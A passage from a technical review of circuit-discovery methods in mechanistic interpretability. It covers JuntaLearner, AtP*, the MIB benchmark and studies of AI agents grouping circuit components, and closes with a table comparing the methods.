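| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
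| Exact noising, one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Arora and colleagues' ranking | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |

The average advantage over single-head tests is at most 0.01. The figure in the last column rises to 0.54 with the best settings for each task and score, but choosing the best of many settings after seeing the results makes any method look better. Using sets does seem to help within the method itself, because starting with large sets gave better results on all three models than training on single heads throughout.

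The gain in speed is clearer. The compute JuntaLearner needs doesn't grow with the number of heads. On the slowest task in Llama 3.1 8B, it took about 15 minutes, compared with 97 for exact noising, but on the two smaller models it was two to eight times slower than exact noising.

### How much could a fast search have missed?

In larger models, even testing every component individually is impractical. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, improved attribution patching for searches of this size and added a way to estimate how large an effect the method might have missed.

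The AtP\* paper identifies two common reasons why the linear estimate gives an important component a score near zero. One is saturation. When a head already puts nearly all its attention on one token, a small change to its inputs has almost no effect, so the slope is close to zero even if a full patch would redirect the attention. To correct for this, AtP\* recalculates the attention weights exactly and uses the linear estimate only for what follows.

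The other reason is cancellation between a component's direct and indirect effects. Suppose a neuron adds 10 to the score directly and takes away 9 through later components, for a true effect of 1. If the linear estimate puts the indirect effect at -10 instead of -9, the estimated total is zero. To address this, AtP\* repeats the gradient calculation once per layer, each time blocking the effects that pass through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the results. Because both effects belong to the same component, even a search that never groups components can suffer from this cancellation.

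Kramár and colleagues also tested a coarse-to-fine search on Pythia models. They patched blocks of components, then looked inside the blocks with the largest effects. This took fewer runs than testing every component, but attribution patching found the most important components with even fewer. So there is little reason to start with large blocks when gradients are available and the components are small.

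To check for missed components, they set aside the top-ranked ones and patch random sets of the rest. The estimated effect of component $n$ is

$$\hat I(n) = (\text{average effect of sets with } n) - (\text{average effect of sets without } n).$$

A statistical test then gives the smallest threshold $\theta$ for which the data support a statement such as "with 99% confidence, no component outside the top 1,024 has an effect larger than $\theta$". Testing more random sets usually lowers $\theta$ toward the largest effect that the ranking missed.

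This bound is more useful than a list of results, but it covers only what each component does when patched alone. The threshold could be correct and very small even if the search missed a redundant pair like b1 and c1. The calculation also assumes additivity, and Kramár and colleagues show that with a simple kind of interaction, the estimate is off by an amount proportional to the share of components patched.

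That error could be useful. For b1, it is the same $-4\rho$ that random removal gives, so a researcher could run the check twice, patching 5% of the components and then 10%. The estimate reflects an individual effect if it stays the same, and growth is a sign of interaction.

### What the benchmark can compare

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that compares search methods on shared models and tasks, including IOI, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. It measures faithfulness by the logit difference, with everything outside the circuit corrupted. Each method produces circuits of many sizes and receives two scores. CPR is the average faithfulness over all sizes, and higher is better, even when a circuit outperforms the full model. CMD is the average distance from a faithfulness of 1, so it penalises circuits that do better or worse than the model, and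 lower is better.

Only one model in the benchmark has a known circuit. Mueller and colleagues trained it to perform IOI with a circuit they had chosen. The score in this test is the chance that a connection from that circuit ranks above one from outside it.

| Method | Score on the known circuit |
|---|---|
| Attribution patching, averaging slopes at several intermediate activations | 0.81 |
| Attribution patching, average activations as the replacement | 0.78 |
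| Learned mask | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching, activations from the corrupted prompt | 0.73 |
| Random ranking | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of one connection at a time | 0.28 |

Learned masks, which consider all connections together, scored lower than the best gradient estimates. The low score for exact patching is surprising, since gradient methods only approximate the same quantity. Mueller and colleagues note that they ran exact patching on fewer examples because it was so slow. They also note that it tests each connection independently, but this can't explain the gap between it and attribution patching, which does the same.

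On ordinary models, attribution patching with averaged slopes did best overall in the original tests. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes further improvements from a competition. One team averaged the scores of several methods, including edge pruning started from a gradient ranking. Another kept only connections whose effect had the same sign across repeated samples of prompts. This improved several scores, but such a rule would also discard a connection that really helps on some prompts and harms on others.

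Methods that worked well on one model often did not work well on another. On IOI, a method that scores whole paths through the model had a CMD of 0.02 in GPT-2 small and 0.57 in Qwen2.5. In their earlier study of neuron circuits, Arora and colleagues had steadier results with another gradient method on Llama 3.1. Compared with the original entries, it had the lowest CMD on three of the five tasks and the second lowest on the other two.

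The 2026 results depend even more on the choice of score. Arora and colleagues' nested masks lead the official ranking with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the next method. A circuit that matched the model at every size would score 1, so these circuits prefer the right answer far more strongly than the model does. They can do this by leaving out components like the Negative Name Movers, which are part of how the model works. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the released circuits with those from their own method, JuntaLearner, on one minus CMD, where 1 is perfect. Over twelve combinations of model and task, JuntaLearner averaged about 0.76 and the nested masks about 0.08.

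Neither score shows whether a search has found every redundant part, because both measure only faithfulness. The model with a known circuit doesn't show this either. Its design follows InterpBench, whose training method penalises contributions from outside the intended circuit (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026, *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*). This discourages the unplanned backups that make ordinary models hard to search.

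The same limitation affects methods that learn from known circuits. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) trains a neural network on models with labelled circuits and uses it to predict circuits in new models. It takes this approach because the effect of one pathway can depend on another entering the same component. However, the results are preliminary, and most of the training examples come from InterpBench, so few of them may show the redundancy found in ordinary models.

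### Can AI agents do the grouping?

Once a search has produced a list of components, someone has to work out which of them have the same function. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave this task to Claude Opus 4.1 for six published circuits. The agent received the list of components and 20 prompts, and could patch activations or inspect what a head attends to. It made about 14 such tool calls per component, wrote a description of each component, and grouped components with similar descriptions.

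Its groups resembled the experts' but seldom matched them exactly. An Opus model that received a fixed set of experimental results and couldn't run more experiments did about as well. Opus could also recite the IOI circuit from memory, including the head numbers. When Haklay and colleagues replaced most of the experimental results with shuffled ones, performance on IOI dropped sharply, so memory alone doesn't explain its success.

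They also developed a test that doesn't depend on published answers. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output, so a grouping scores well when swaps within groups change the output less than swaps between groups. On IOI, the experts' groups scored 0.21, the agent's averaged 0.03 and random groups averaged −0.28. On acronym completion, the agent's best run scored 0.30 and the experts' groups scored 0.16. The experts aren't always right. They labelled one head in Pythia-160M a Previous Token Head, but on ordinary text it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

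Khan and colleagues reduced the risk of memorised answers by using 84 small models built from known programs. Agents had to assign each of 163 components to one of five roles. The best agent got 79% right, while always choosing the most common role would have got 44%. The agents usually formed sensible hypotheses but had more trouble testing them, because their plans were incomplete or their code failed to run. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly explained 8 of 10 components, including redundant ones, in a published circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B.

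Newer models would probably do better on both tests. But in each study the agents received the circuit in advance and examined its components one at a time, so the results don't show whether agents could find a backup missing from that circuit. An agent could run the follow-up searches that people tend to skip, such as removing each group it finds and testing the rest of the model again.

### The methods compared

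The table adds three methods from earlier sections: group screening with interactions, combined noising and denoising, and conditional co-ablation. All the methods need a known behaviour to score.

| Method | Tests needed | Interactions covered | Prior knowledge required | Typical misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse-to-fine search | about 150 in the GPT-2 small example | only those inside a tested group | how to group the components | opposing heads in one layer; redundant heads in different layers |
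| AtP\* | a few runs per prompt pair, plus one gradient calculation per layer | none | matched prompts | redundant components |
| Combined noising and denoising | about twice those of a single search | simple AND and OR arrangements | relative sizes of the two circuits | stacked gates; components whose effect changes sign |
| Group screening with interactions | 66 extra tests for pairs of attention layers in GPT-2 small | pairs of groups | how to group the components | interactions that cancel; three-way redundancy |
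| Random removal with regression | 100 to 400 for 1,024 heads | none separately, though some redundancy raises the averages | roughly how few heads matter | heads with several substitutes |
| ProxySPEX | 5,000 for each group of 96 heads | several components at once, if smaller combinations also matter | which layers to search together | interactions between separate groups; odd-or-even patterns |
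| Learned masks | one training run, or one per circuit size in older versions | joint effects within the circuit it keeps | a score that gradient descent can use | spare components that the finished circuit doesn't need |
| JuntaLearner | one training run, at a cost that doesn't grow with the number of heads | joint effects of the sets it samples | matched prompts with a right and a wrong answer | combinations it rarely samples |
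| Conditional co-ablation | two per candidate | those with the chosen main components | the main components | backups for components nobody has found |
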